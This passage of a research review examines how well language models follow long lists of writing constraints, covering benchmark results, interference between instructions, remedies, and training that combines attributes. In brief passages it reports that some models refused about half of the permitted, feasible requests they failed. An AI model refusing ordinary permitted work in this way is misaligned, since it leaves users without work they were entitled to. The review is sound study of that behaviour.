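72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

The models start at 72.0% with one constraint, and each further constraint lowers the rate by 7.8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, this formula gives 40.8% (72.0% × 0.922⁷), and the measured rate was 40.7%. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of one to eight constraints, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

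The joint success rate fell much faster. The models met the whole request in 70.7% of cases when it had one constraint and 5.7% when it had eight. These are the results for some of the models, in percent, averaged over lists of all lengths:

| Model | Individual constraints met | All constraints met | List length at which joint success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 7 |
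| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 39.4 | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6 | 31.6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0 | 18.8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6 | 11.6 | 2 |

GPT-5.5's 64.2% score includes results on many short lists of constraints, so it does not mean that the model usually satisfies twelve. The scores also depend on how much each model could write. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked second with a limit of 16,384 tokens but tenth with 4,096, because its reasoning used up the smaller limit.

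### Why joint success was 5.7% and not 0.08%

If every model met each constraint 41% of the time, and failures were independent, the rate of meeting all eight constraints together would be 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%. The measured rate was about seventy times higher.

Much of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. If one model out of fifteen meets 90% of constraints and the other fourteen each meet 37%, the average is about 41%. But the strong model meets all eight constraints 43% of the time, which alone raises the group's joint rate to about 2.9%. Raising the average to the eighth power underestimates the joint rate because a strong model's advantage grows with every constraint.

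The constraints also differ in difficulty. Models avoided a forbidden word in 90% of checks but wrote a palindromic sentence in only 14%. Mixing easy and hard constraints at random would not raise the rate at which models satisfy all of them together. But discarding incompatible sets can leave easy constraints together more often than chance would, and models succeed more often on those prompts.

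Failures within one answer are also weakly correlated, usually because two constraints depend on the same feature. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail both a sentence count and an acrostic (where the first letters of the sentences spell a word). The average correlation of 0.067 probably understates how often whole answers fail, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair of constraints, and a few models that behave differently hardly affect a median.

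Some models do seem to either meet all the constraints in a request or fail most of them together. Gemini 3.1 Pro's joint rate is only 2.7 points below its individual rate, compared with a gap of 34 points for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible requests that they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the constraints at once.

### Whether a longer list makes each instruction harder

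Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate and that particular pairs of constraints do not interfere. The correlations support this, since only one of 601 pairs showed even a slight tendency for models to meet one constraint by breaking the other.

Accumulation explains only part of the decline, because each constraint also becomes harder to meet as the list grows, even though no particular pair of constraints is responsible. If each constraint had stayed equally hard, the individual rate would have remained at 72%, but it fell to 41% with eight constraints. The models wrote the right number of paragraphs every time when that was the only constraint, but in only 40% of checks across lists of all lengths. Compliance fell twice as fast for constraints on structure, which a model must keep track of throughout the text, as for constraints on vocabulary.

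Refusals and cut-off answers account for part of this effect. With a larger output limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept a 0.877 share of its individual success rate for each added constraint, up from 0.730. Claude 4.7 Opus kept 0.977, close to the share of 1 expected if each added constraint brought only its own failure rate.

Xu and colleagues found no decline in the individual rate as the number of demands grew. Models met only 33% to 40% of format constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, but this rate did not fall between one constraint and three. The joint rate, the share of tasks in which models met every demand, fell from 33.4% to 12.5%. For content and style, models met 84% to 93% of individual demands at every list length, while the joint rate fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three demands to 28.3% for tasks with 15 to 20.

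However, the way Xu and colleagues selected tasks could hide a decline. They kept a task only if a strong model solved it in at least one of eight attempts. A task with three hard constraints is less likely to pass that test than a task with one, so the tasks they kept with more constraints may contain easier constraints.

ManyIFEval avoids this problem by giving the same writing tasks with one to ten instructions. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, chose 15 kinds of instruction that a program can check and combined only compatible ones. GPT-4o's success rate on individual instructions fell from 0.94 with one instruction to 0.85 with ten, according to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026). If failures were independent, the model would follow all ten instructions at a rate of 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20. The measured rate was 0.21, so the accumulation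 of separate failures explains nearly all of the low success rate on the full set. Had the individual rate stayed at 0.94, the same calculation would give about 0.54, so a small drop on each instruction greatly reduces the chance of following all ten.

Harada and colleagues also show that a judge model can easily miss such failures. With ten instructions, GPT-4o as judge passed 65.7% of answers as fully correct, while the verifier passed 21.3%. With five instructions, the gap was smaller (81.5% against 57.4%). A judge can pass a bad answer by overlooking just one broken instruction, and long lists give it more opportunities to do so. This is a reason to distrust high joint scores for tone or humour, where no verifier exists.

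### Instructions that block one another

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* attributes the decline to interference. It uses 22 instructions with verifiers, including "at most 50 words", a heading called "Assumptions" and output in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data between programs. Three models received random lists of up to 20 of these instructions to follow while giving advice. The table shows the percentage of individual instructions they followed.

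| Instructions in the list | 1 | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 84.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

These numbers are not comparable with Vasileva's 5.7%, which is a joint rate. The lists also differ, because nobody removed the contradictory ones. A list of 20 leaves out only two of the 22 instructions, so it has about an 82% chance of containing any given pair. Fifteen pairs are contradictory, so a list of 20 contains about twelve contradictions on average, and no model, however capable, could follow all of it.

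The instruction to use JSON causes most of the contradictions. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which made it impossible to follow four of the others, including the "Assumptions" heading and a summary line at the end. The JSON instruction contradicts nine others in the pool, so a model that follows it can fail as many as nine instructions, while a model that ignores it fails only one. Some of the gap between GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may reflect this choice rather than ability. On programming tasks with 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini nearly matched Sonnet.

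Vasileva tested contradictory requests separately and found that all 15 models made similar choices. When a prompt banned a letter and also required a word containing it, the models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports that the model follows some pairs of instructions together less often than their separate success rates predict, even though a text could satisfy both. It finds such conflicts in about 12% of the 216 satisfiable pairs (26 pairs), but gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6% (10 to 25 pairs). The interval does not contain the estimate, so 12% is not a reliable figure.

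The evidence that such conflicts exist is stronger than the evidence for how many there are. The pattern of conflicts was only weakly similar across the three models (the rank correlations were between 0.23 and 0.28). Some pairs of instructions helped each other. For example, models were more likely to name their sources when another instruction gave them a section to put the sources in.

Vasileva was unlikely to find many conflicts of this kind, because the program screened out incompatible sets and an earlier review rejected candidate constraints that fixed several features of the text at once, such as a demand for JSON. The two results therefore mostly concern different prompts. When the instructions in a list are compatible, failures mainly accumulate, but in an unscreened list a few instructions can block many others. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and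 Muthusamy, 2025) also found that tension and conflict between instructions were an important cause of the decline on lists of up to ten.

Careful screening does not always prevent conflict. Harada and colleagues also tested programming with up to six style rules that they chose to be compatible. Kutomanov reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time with five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%. Accumulation cannot explain these drops, because these are success rates for a single rule. One possible cause is a rule requiring a standard licence notice, whose lines are already almost 79 characters long before a programmer adds comment marks.

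Instructions to write an email that is slightly funny, moderately persuasive and under 120 words contain no contradiction of this kind. But company prompts that several people have extended over the years may well contain some, and using a stronger model would not remove them.

### Five hundred words and forty replacements

Other researchers have tested much longer lists of very simple instructions. In IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that Kutomanov summarises, 20 models wrote business reports that had to include every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. The best model included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

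Vasileva's formula would predict almost no success at that length, so the rate of decline depends on the type of instruction. Required words are among the easiest constraints in Vasileva's test too. Success with them is also a poor guide to success with style instructions, because a writer can add a word without changing the rest of the text, whereas formality affects every sentence.

The models in IFScale declined in three ways. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then dropped quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout fell fast at first and then more slowly. A good result on a short list is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a long one, especially for models of the first type.

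Models stop following all their instructions at once much earlier. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost no answer followed all of them, however the list was formatted.

Kutomanov tried to remove all interference between rules. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another while copying a text of random words. The rules could not contradict each other, and none depended on the meaning of the text. Kutomanov estimated from 642,430 replacements that GPT-4o mini could be given 37 or 38 rules and still get 95% of replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the estimate fell to 18 or 19.

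The first estimate now looks doubtful. A follow-up paper, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), changed the statistical model and lowered the standard from 95% to 50% correct. It estimated capacities of 10 to 36 rules for seven models, including GPT-4o mini. A lower standard should give a higher capacity, yet GPT-4o mini's is now at most 36, so the new statistical model must have lowered the estimate considerably.

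The follow-up also describes an error that the first study missed, in which the model sometimes replaced words that no rule covered. In answers that kept the original number of words per line, these extra replacements were more common than failed ones. In two thirds of the answers with extra replacements, the model made every required replacement correctly. A test that checks only what the user asked for would miss these errors, as it would miss the side effects that Chang and colleagues measured.

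### Planning, retries and rewritten prompts

If failures accumulate, a user might be able to reduce them by having the model plan, check its work or try again. Vasileva tested each remedy on three models:

- **Planning before writing** made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5 even dropped below 50% joint success at seven constraints instead of eight, compared with a prompt of the same length that did not ask for a plan.
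- **Checking and revising the answer** did nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus, but it raised joint success by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- **Five attempts**, with success if any one of them met every constraint, raised joint success by at most 22 to 24 points on GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. Independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54 points.

Revision and retries allowed the models to handle one or two more constraints. Retries helped less than expected because the models repeated their mistakes, even though almost all of the five texts were different. Failures are correlated across attempts at the same prompt, unlike failures of separate constraints within one answer, which are nearly independent. Someone who has received four failed drafts of an email should therefore change the request before asking for a fifth.

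More room to reason seems to help more than an instruction to plan. When Xu and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3.5 27B, its joint success on format constraints rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. The 9-billion-parameter version improved from 16.0% to 28.0%, which is better than the larger model without reasoning. Reasoning also increased token use from about 700 per answer to more than 5,000. Vasileva's result for planning is consistent with this, because models that already reason before they answer may gain little from a request to plan.

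*Instruction Stacking Collapse* tested a remedy that needs only one rewrite per list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grouped related instructions, merged overlapping ones and stated which should take priority in a conflict. The rewritten list was then used for every later question. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised the individual rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself fell by 1.2 points, which is within the range of chance.

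Reordering the instructions or adding text alone did not produce these gains. In a smaller test on nine models, the weaker ones again tended to gain more, although GPT-5.5 still gained 4 points. A strong model may already sort the instructions as it processes them.

Even with the rewritten list, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of 20 instructions. The gain may also be less useful than it appears. If the model is instructed in the rewritten list to drop JSON when it conflicts with other instructions, it could follow more instructions, but a user whose program needs JSON would get a worse answer.

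Elder and colleagues applied their remedy after the model had answered. The remedy raised the instruction-following rate by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

### What newer models have changed

In Vasileva's results, joint success rose far more with newer models than with larger ones. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as the 70B version but scored only 0.8 points higher. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, joint success rose from 18.8% to 64.2%. Part of that gain came from fewer refusals, which made up about half of GPT-5.2's failures on possible requests and 17% of GPT-5.5's.

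Interference between instructions can also disappear from one model generation to the next. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) asked models to solve programming problems while following demands about output format, persona and urgency. With GPT-4o mini, all eight combinations of three demands reduced correctness by more than the sum of their separate effects, by 7.6 points on average. GPT-4o showed a smaller effect of 4.2 points, and the GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent effect.

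Xu and colleagues report less encouraging evidence of progress. The Claude and open-weight models in their test met a single format constraint between 16% and 41% of the time, and with three constraints each model's success rate fell to about a third of its single-constraint rate. If failures were independent, the stronger models' rates should have fallen by a smaller proportion. Only the two Gemini models showed a smaller drop, to about half their single-constraint rates. One reason may be that some tasks make all their constraints hard to meet, so failures cluster on those tasks for both strong and weak models.

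None of these three studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and neither did IFScale, ManyIFEval, *Instruction Stacking Collapse* or either of Kutomanov's studies. ManyIFEval tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its 21% figure is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write documents in which each instruction applied either to one section or to the whole text. The scores below are weighted averages over individual instructions, with a maximum of 1, so they do not show how often a document met every instruction.

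| Model | Instructions for single sections | Instructions for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did slightly worse than their predecessors in both settings. Every model except GPT-5 nano did worse when the instructions covered the whole text, even though those tasks had far fewer instructions. The instructions seem to interfere with each other because they all apply to the same passage.

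The scores in the second column probably reflect more than ability, because GPT-5 nano, a small and much weaker model, matched GPT-5.5 there. Goldstein and colleagues did not check whether the instructions within each task conflict, so some tasks may contain contradictions that hold back strong models as much as weak ones. The judge model that scored many of the instructions was also fairly unreliable, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels.

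Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of instructions in one section fixed while adding more to the rest of the document, which shows more clearly whether a long list makes each instruction harder to follow. Each increase in the number of instructions elsewhere lowered GPT-5 nano's score for the section by 5.5% on average, but Claude Opus 4.8's by only 0.4% and GPT-5.5's by 1.5%. Strong models therefore largely avoid this interference, at least when each instruction applies to its own part of the text. Users can take advantage of this by, for example, asking for a joke in the opening line instead of humour throughout.

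*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tests the reliability of the newest models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture. Only a small part of it concerns strict formatting or prohibitions, and none of it uses long lists of instructions. But it does measure another kind of joint success, because the tasks come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it answers each variant correctly four times, with all 16 answers correct.

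| Model | Single answers correct (%) | All 16 correct (%) | All 16 correct if failures were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 34 |

The models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent, because their errors were concentrated on particular tasks. Even so, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 grew from 4.4 points on single answers to almost 19 points on sets of 16. Small error rates still add up in the best models, although these rates are far lower than those in Vasileva's test.

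Most of the remaining errors involved pictures. On the tasks closest to following written rules, which Kelly and colleagues classify with arithmetic and sorting, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3% of groups. Gemini 4 Carbon, a larger model than Neon, passed 97.5% at high reasoning effort but only 55.1% at low effort. A model's reliability on simple rules can therefore depend heavily on its effort setting, which many users never see.

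## Whether training on some combinations carries over to others

A developer can train a model on some unusual combinations of style attributes, but not on all 15,625 combinations of six graded attributes. Training therefore helps with rare combinations as a whole only if training on some of them also improves the model's output on the others.

The training studies described earlier don't settle whether training on some combinations carries over to others. Chang and colleagues trained a model on requests for one attribute, and it did not get better at combining two. LingGen was trained on random subsets of 40 attributes, but its test included only combinations that a real writer had produced.

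### Holding out combinations

Suppose a developer trains a model to write positive or negative reviews in the past or present tense. The training texts cover every combination except positive reviews in the present tense, and they still include many positive reviews and many present-tense ones. If the model then writes positive present-tense reviews as reliably as the other three kinds, it has learned the two attributes separately. If it does worse on them, some of what it learned applies only to particular pairs of attributes.

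*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) formally requires that no combination of attributes appear in both the training and test sets, and that every individual attribute in the test set also appear in the training set.

The result depends heavily on which combinations the researcher leaves out of training. If every training text is either positive and past or negative and present, a model can fit them all while ignoring the tense label, because the sentiment label already determines the tense. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) points out that researchers have no agreed version of this test and that most versions are fairly weak, because a strict one would have to cover an enormous number of combinations.

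### Early results on small models

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, ran the test on everyday conversations labelled with six emotions and four dialogue acts, such as asking a question. They trained on 18 of the 24 combinations and tested on the other six. Their base model, DialoGPT, had 117 million parameters. Classifiers then checked the replies, with these results in percent:

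| Method | Emotion, seen | Emotion, unseen | Act, seen | Act, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 71.3 | 67.3 | 43.2 | 33.5 |
| DCG | 71.1 | 70.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 |

CTRL, the method that puts labels in front of the text, lost almost ten points on dialogue acts when the combination was new. DCG, the remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, lost almost nothing. It uses one shared network to turn all the labels into vectors and adds a term to the training loss:

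L = −log [ P(r | d, c) / (P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′)) ]

Here r is the reply, d is the dialogue so far, c is the correct combination of labels, and each c′ is a combination with at least one wrong label. The loss is low only if the reply is much more likely with the correct labels than with wrong ones, so the model can't ignore a label. Without this term, accuracy on unseen combinations fell by about ten points for emotion and by one point for acts.

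DCG's tiny gap for acts is not very impressive, because DCG did worse than CTRL on the seen combinations. An accuracy of 39% is also low, since guessing among four acts would give 25%.

Zhong and colleagues then showed how much such results depend on the split. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, uses four collections of reviews with between 8 and 40 combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. It has three versions:

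- **Hold-Out** leaves out one combination at a time.
- **ACD** leaves out half of them, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in the two halves differ as much as possible.
- **Few-Shot** trains on the fewest combinations that still include every attribute. For the collection with 40 combinations, five are enough.

The table shows percent accuracy, first on seen combinations and then on unseen ones. Each figure is an average over the attributes, so the success rate for getting every attribute right at once would be lower.

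| Method | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| Prior CTG | 73.6 → 49.9 | 78.2 → 50.1 | 85.2 → 51.7 |
| Llama 2, five examples in the prompt | 62.6 → 40.8 | 63.0 → 42.1 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
| ChatGPT, five examples in the prompt | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

DCG lost only three points when one combination was missing from the training data, but almost 20 in the Few-Shot version of the test, where CTRL lost 12. DCG's success in 2023 came from a test in which three quarters of the combinations were in the training data. Random splits can also hide poor performance on unseen combinations. On one dataset, CTRL and DCG lost almost nothing when a random half of the combinations was missing.

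Prior CTG, which learns each attribute separately and combines them afterwards, lost 24 points even in the easiest version. The prompted models also lost accuracy, although nobody had trained them for the task. They may have relied on the examples in the prompt, which would help less when no example shows the wanted combination.

Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce the loss by rehearsing the test during training. Their method, Meta-MCTG, makes a trial update on one batch of texts, B₁, and checks the updated copy on a second batch, B₂, that recombines the attributes of the first. It then changes the original weights θ to reduce

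L(θ; B₁) + λL(θ − α∇L(θ; B₁); B₂)

where α is the size of the trial step and λ is the weight on the second batch. This raised accuracy on unseen combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but in ten of them by less than a point, and never by more than 3.64. The method also can't be used in the Few-Shot version, whose training data offer no combinations to rehearse with.

### Practising three skills and writing with five

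Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested larger models on Skill-Mix, a task closer to creative writing. The model gets a topic and k named skills, such as metaphor, and must show all of them in at most k − 1 sentences (or one sentence if k is 1). It gets no credit for a skill that it names in the text.

Zhao and colleagues divided 101 skills by category. They used the 53 literary and rhetorical skills in training combinations and held out the other 48, which included logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's minds. GPT-4 wrote and graded about 25,000 texts, and the researchers kept the 13,957 with full marks: 4,077 with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, so the models practised every held-out skill alone but never in a combination.

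A text could earn k + 3 points, one for each of the k skills and one each for topic, coherence and length. GPT-4 graded each text three times, and the majority decided each point. The table shows how often, in percent, the models earned full marks with held-out skills. A user who asks for a single text should expect lower rates, because each model wrote three texts per combination and only the best one counted.

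| Training texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, none | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, one skill | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, one or two skills | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B, one to three skills | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B, one skill | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B, one or two skills | 85 | 37 | 17 | 10 |
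| Mistral 7B, one to three skills | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

The rows for single-skill training serve as a control. After that training, Llama showed a single held-out skill 87% of the time, up from 46%, but it hardly improved at combining three. Training on texts that combined two skills raised its success with three from 5% to 25%. Practice at combining skills therefore helped the model in a way that better knowledge of individual skills did not, and the benefit carried over to skills it had never practised combining.

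This is the best evidence that a developer could train on pairs of attributes and get some improvement on larger sets. But the improvement shrinks quickly as the sets grow. After the full training, Llama succeeded with one held-out skill 96% of the time. If combining skills added no difficulty, it would have succeeded with three about 88% of the time (0.96³), but it did so only 37% of the time. This must be partly because the model had only two sentences in which to show three skills.

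The models did better with held-out skills than with the ones they had practised combining. When combining three skills, Llama reached 37% with held-out skills and 24% with practised ones. The held-out skills were probably easier to combine, since Llama did better with pairs of them even before training (28% against 17%). The practised skills also mostly appeared in new combinations of three, because 53 skills form 23,426 such combinations and the 3,603 training texts can cover at most 15% of them.

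Training on texts that combined more skills helped Llama more than training on a larger number of texts. After training on a random sample of 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of them with three skills, Llama succeeded 30% of the time with three skills and 11% with four when tested on all 101 skills. After training on the full set of about 10,000 texts with one or two skills, it succeeded 17% and 1% of the time.

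GPT-4 might favour models trained on its own writing, so Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the Llama texts too. Claude graded more leniently, giving full marks for three skills in 57% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-4, but its grades also showed a large improvement.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining, but one of their later experiments is some evidence against this. They added about 1,000 training texts with four skills and tested the models on five uncommon skills. With skills used in training, success rose from 3% to 16% for Llama and from 0% to 23% for Mistral. With held-out skills, it rose from 2% to 5% for Llama and fell from 3% to 2% for Mistral. The extra training seems to have helped mainly with the skills it covered, though these are small percentages from single training runs.

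### One dataset per attribute

Developers can also avoid training on combinations. They train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each attribute and merge the adapters when a user asks for several attributes. Six attributes would then need only six datasets.

In *One Arrow, Many Targets*, Roy and Mishra (2024) compared this plan with training on summaries that people had written to meet several requirements at once. They controlled two attributes at a time on compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B. Length and topic were easy to control, and both models could vary them to some degree before any training. It was hard to control how much detail the summaries gave and how much text they copied from the article.

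The next table shows the average length, in words, of the copied stretches in summaries when the prompt specified both a length and a level of copying (normal, high or full). "Examples" means supervised fine-tuning and "preferences" means preference training. The merged adapters have equal weights.

| Model and training | Normal | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no training | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
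| Llama, joint examples | 48.9 | 52.8 | 111.9 |
| Llama, joint preferences | 3.9 | 3.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama, merged, examples | 70.6 | 62.7 | 78.2 |
| Llama, merged, preferences | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Mistral, joint preferences | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Mistral, merged, preferences | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

Joint training taught Llama to copy more when the prompt asked for full copying, but Llama barely learned the difference between normal and high copying. Supervised fine-tuning also made it copy long passages when the prompt asked for a normal amount. Merging gave a similar but weaker result, and Mistral learned nothing useful from either method. Roy and Mishra call jointly labelled data the most promising approach but no guarantee. The results support that caveat more clearly than the claim that the approach is the most promising.

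*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* gives a clearer test of merging, because it counts a text as a success only if both sentiment and topic are right. It compares three ways to merge: averaging the adapters' weights, averaging their outputs inside the model, and summing those outputs. These are the joint success rates in percent, averaged over three sets of prompts; guessing would give 12.5%.

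| Adapters used | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| Sentiment only | 25.7 | 26.4 | 21.5 |
| Topic only | 22.6 | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| Both, outputs added | 23.9 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Both, outputs averaged | 22.3 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| Both, weights averaged | 22.9 | 24.4 | 26.2 |

The best way to merge adapters differed between models, but no merged pair did much better than the best single adapter. On Llama 3, an adapter trained only for sentiment got both attributes right more often than any merged pair. On the other two models, the best merged pair beat the best single adapter by less than half a point. Many of the prompts were image captions, which a model can't easily turn into business news. This explains some of the low scores, but not why a second adapter added so little.

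Merging did work when the adapters all controlled the same attribute. Adding the outputs of three sentiment adapters, each trained on different reviews, usually controlled sentiment better than using any one of them alone.

### Teaching a model the word "and"

If separately trained parts don't combine well, a developer could train the combining step itself. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues trained a vector for each of 15 instructions, such as "answer in German" or "use 70 to 90 words". The model takes these vectors as input, like words, and its weights don't change. They then trained one more vector to mean "and", using pairs drawn from 11 of the instructions and leaving the other four out of this stage.

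The table shows joint success rates in percent for Qwen3 8B. "New" combinations include at least one of the four held-out instructions. The "and" vector was never trained on any combination of three instructions.

| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Vectors without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
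| Vectors with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Vectors with "and", plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The learned "and" carried over well from two instructions to three, where it raised success on new combinations from 33.2% to 59.5%. The vectors with "and" did 14 points worse on new pairs than on seen ones, but written instructions did 19 points worse. Training "and" could not have affected the written instructions, so the new pairs must be harder. One of them asks for title case in German, which has its own rules for capital letters. A drop from seen to unseen combinations is therefore weak evidence of poor transfer unless the researcher also measures how hard the unseen ones are for an untrained model.

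The vectors do not always outperform written instructions. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters met three new instructions 39.5% of the time with the vectors and 40.2% of the time with written instructions. Using both raised the rate to 52.9%, so the two methods seem to fail on different requests. All 15 instructions are rules that a program can check, and Radevski and colleagues leave tone and style to later work.

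### Variety, independence and size

The clearest evidence on the effect of training on more combinations comes from image models. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on pictures of simple shapes. With the total number of pictures fixed, training on more combinations of colour and shape raised accuracy on the combinations left out of training, while more pictures per combination gave no consistent gain. The models got about 40% of the left-out combinations right when each shape appeared with only two colours on average, and all of them right with six or more colours per shape.

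A language model has learned what "formal" means before fine-tuning, so it may need fewer combinations than this. Still, the results on text show the same trend. The mixed set of 8,000 texts in the study by Zhao and colleagues worked better than a larger but simpler one, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that a larger and more varied set of training constraints helped with unfamiliar ones. Variety of one kind may not help with another. In *From Complex to Simple* (2024), models trained on instructions that mixed several categories of constraint usually did worse than the original model on unfamiliar constraints from a single category.

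A few carefully chosen combinations can provide a lot of variety. Five of the 15,625 combinations are enough to include every level of all six attributes, but each level of humour would then appear with only one level of formality. With 25 well-chosen combinations (an orthogonal array), every level of each attribute appears exactly once with every level of each other attribute. None of these studies tested whether training on such a set would be enough to carry over to the other combinations.

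Attributes also have to be independent enough to recombine. Sethi and colleagues found that combinations of colour and shape transferred perfectly with enough variety in the training data, but combinations of shape and number did not, even when training covered three quarters of them, mostly because the models drew objects that touched and merged. In a model with four attributes, asking for a position outside the training range cut accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% but left accuracy on colour at 100%. Reading difficulty and formality may be more like shape and number, since both depend on the choice of words.

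Evidence on the effect of model size is limited. In the experiment by Radevski and colleagues, the vectors' success rate with three new instructions was 60.7% at 4 billion parameters, 59.5% at 8 billion and 68.0% at 14 billion. Mistral 7B learned to combine skills better than Llama 2 13B, so the quality of the base model can matter more than its number of parameters.

The training method may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning overfits combinations that are common in the training data, and that reinforcement learning does better on new ones. Most of the text studies above used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may understate what training can do. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 900 expert-written examples raised the per-constraint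 rate of Qwen3 4B by 15.5 points on new tasks. But new tasks can contain familiar combinations, so this result doesn't show how the model would handle unfamiliar ones.

None of the text studies that held out combinations trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't easily run the test on models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because holding out a combination requires knowing what was in the training data, and only the developers know that. Large models may need less training on combinations. GPT-4 could already combine five skills reasonably well without it, while Llama 2 13B combined three only 4% of the time.

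The other large gap in the evidence concerns graded attributes. A skill in the Skill-Mix task is either present or absent, and in the one study with ordered levels, Llama failed to distinguish normal copying from high copying. A developer could test this by training a large open-weight model on pairs of graded attributes, such as slight humour with moderate persuasiveness, and then prompting it for three or more at once.
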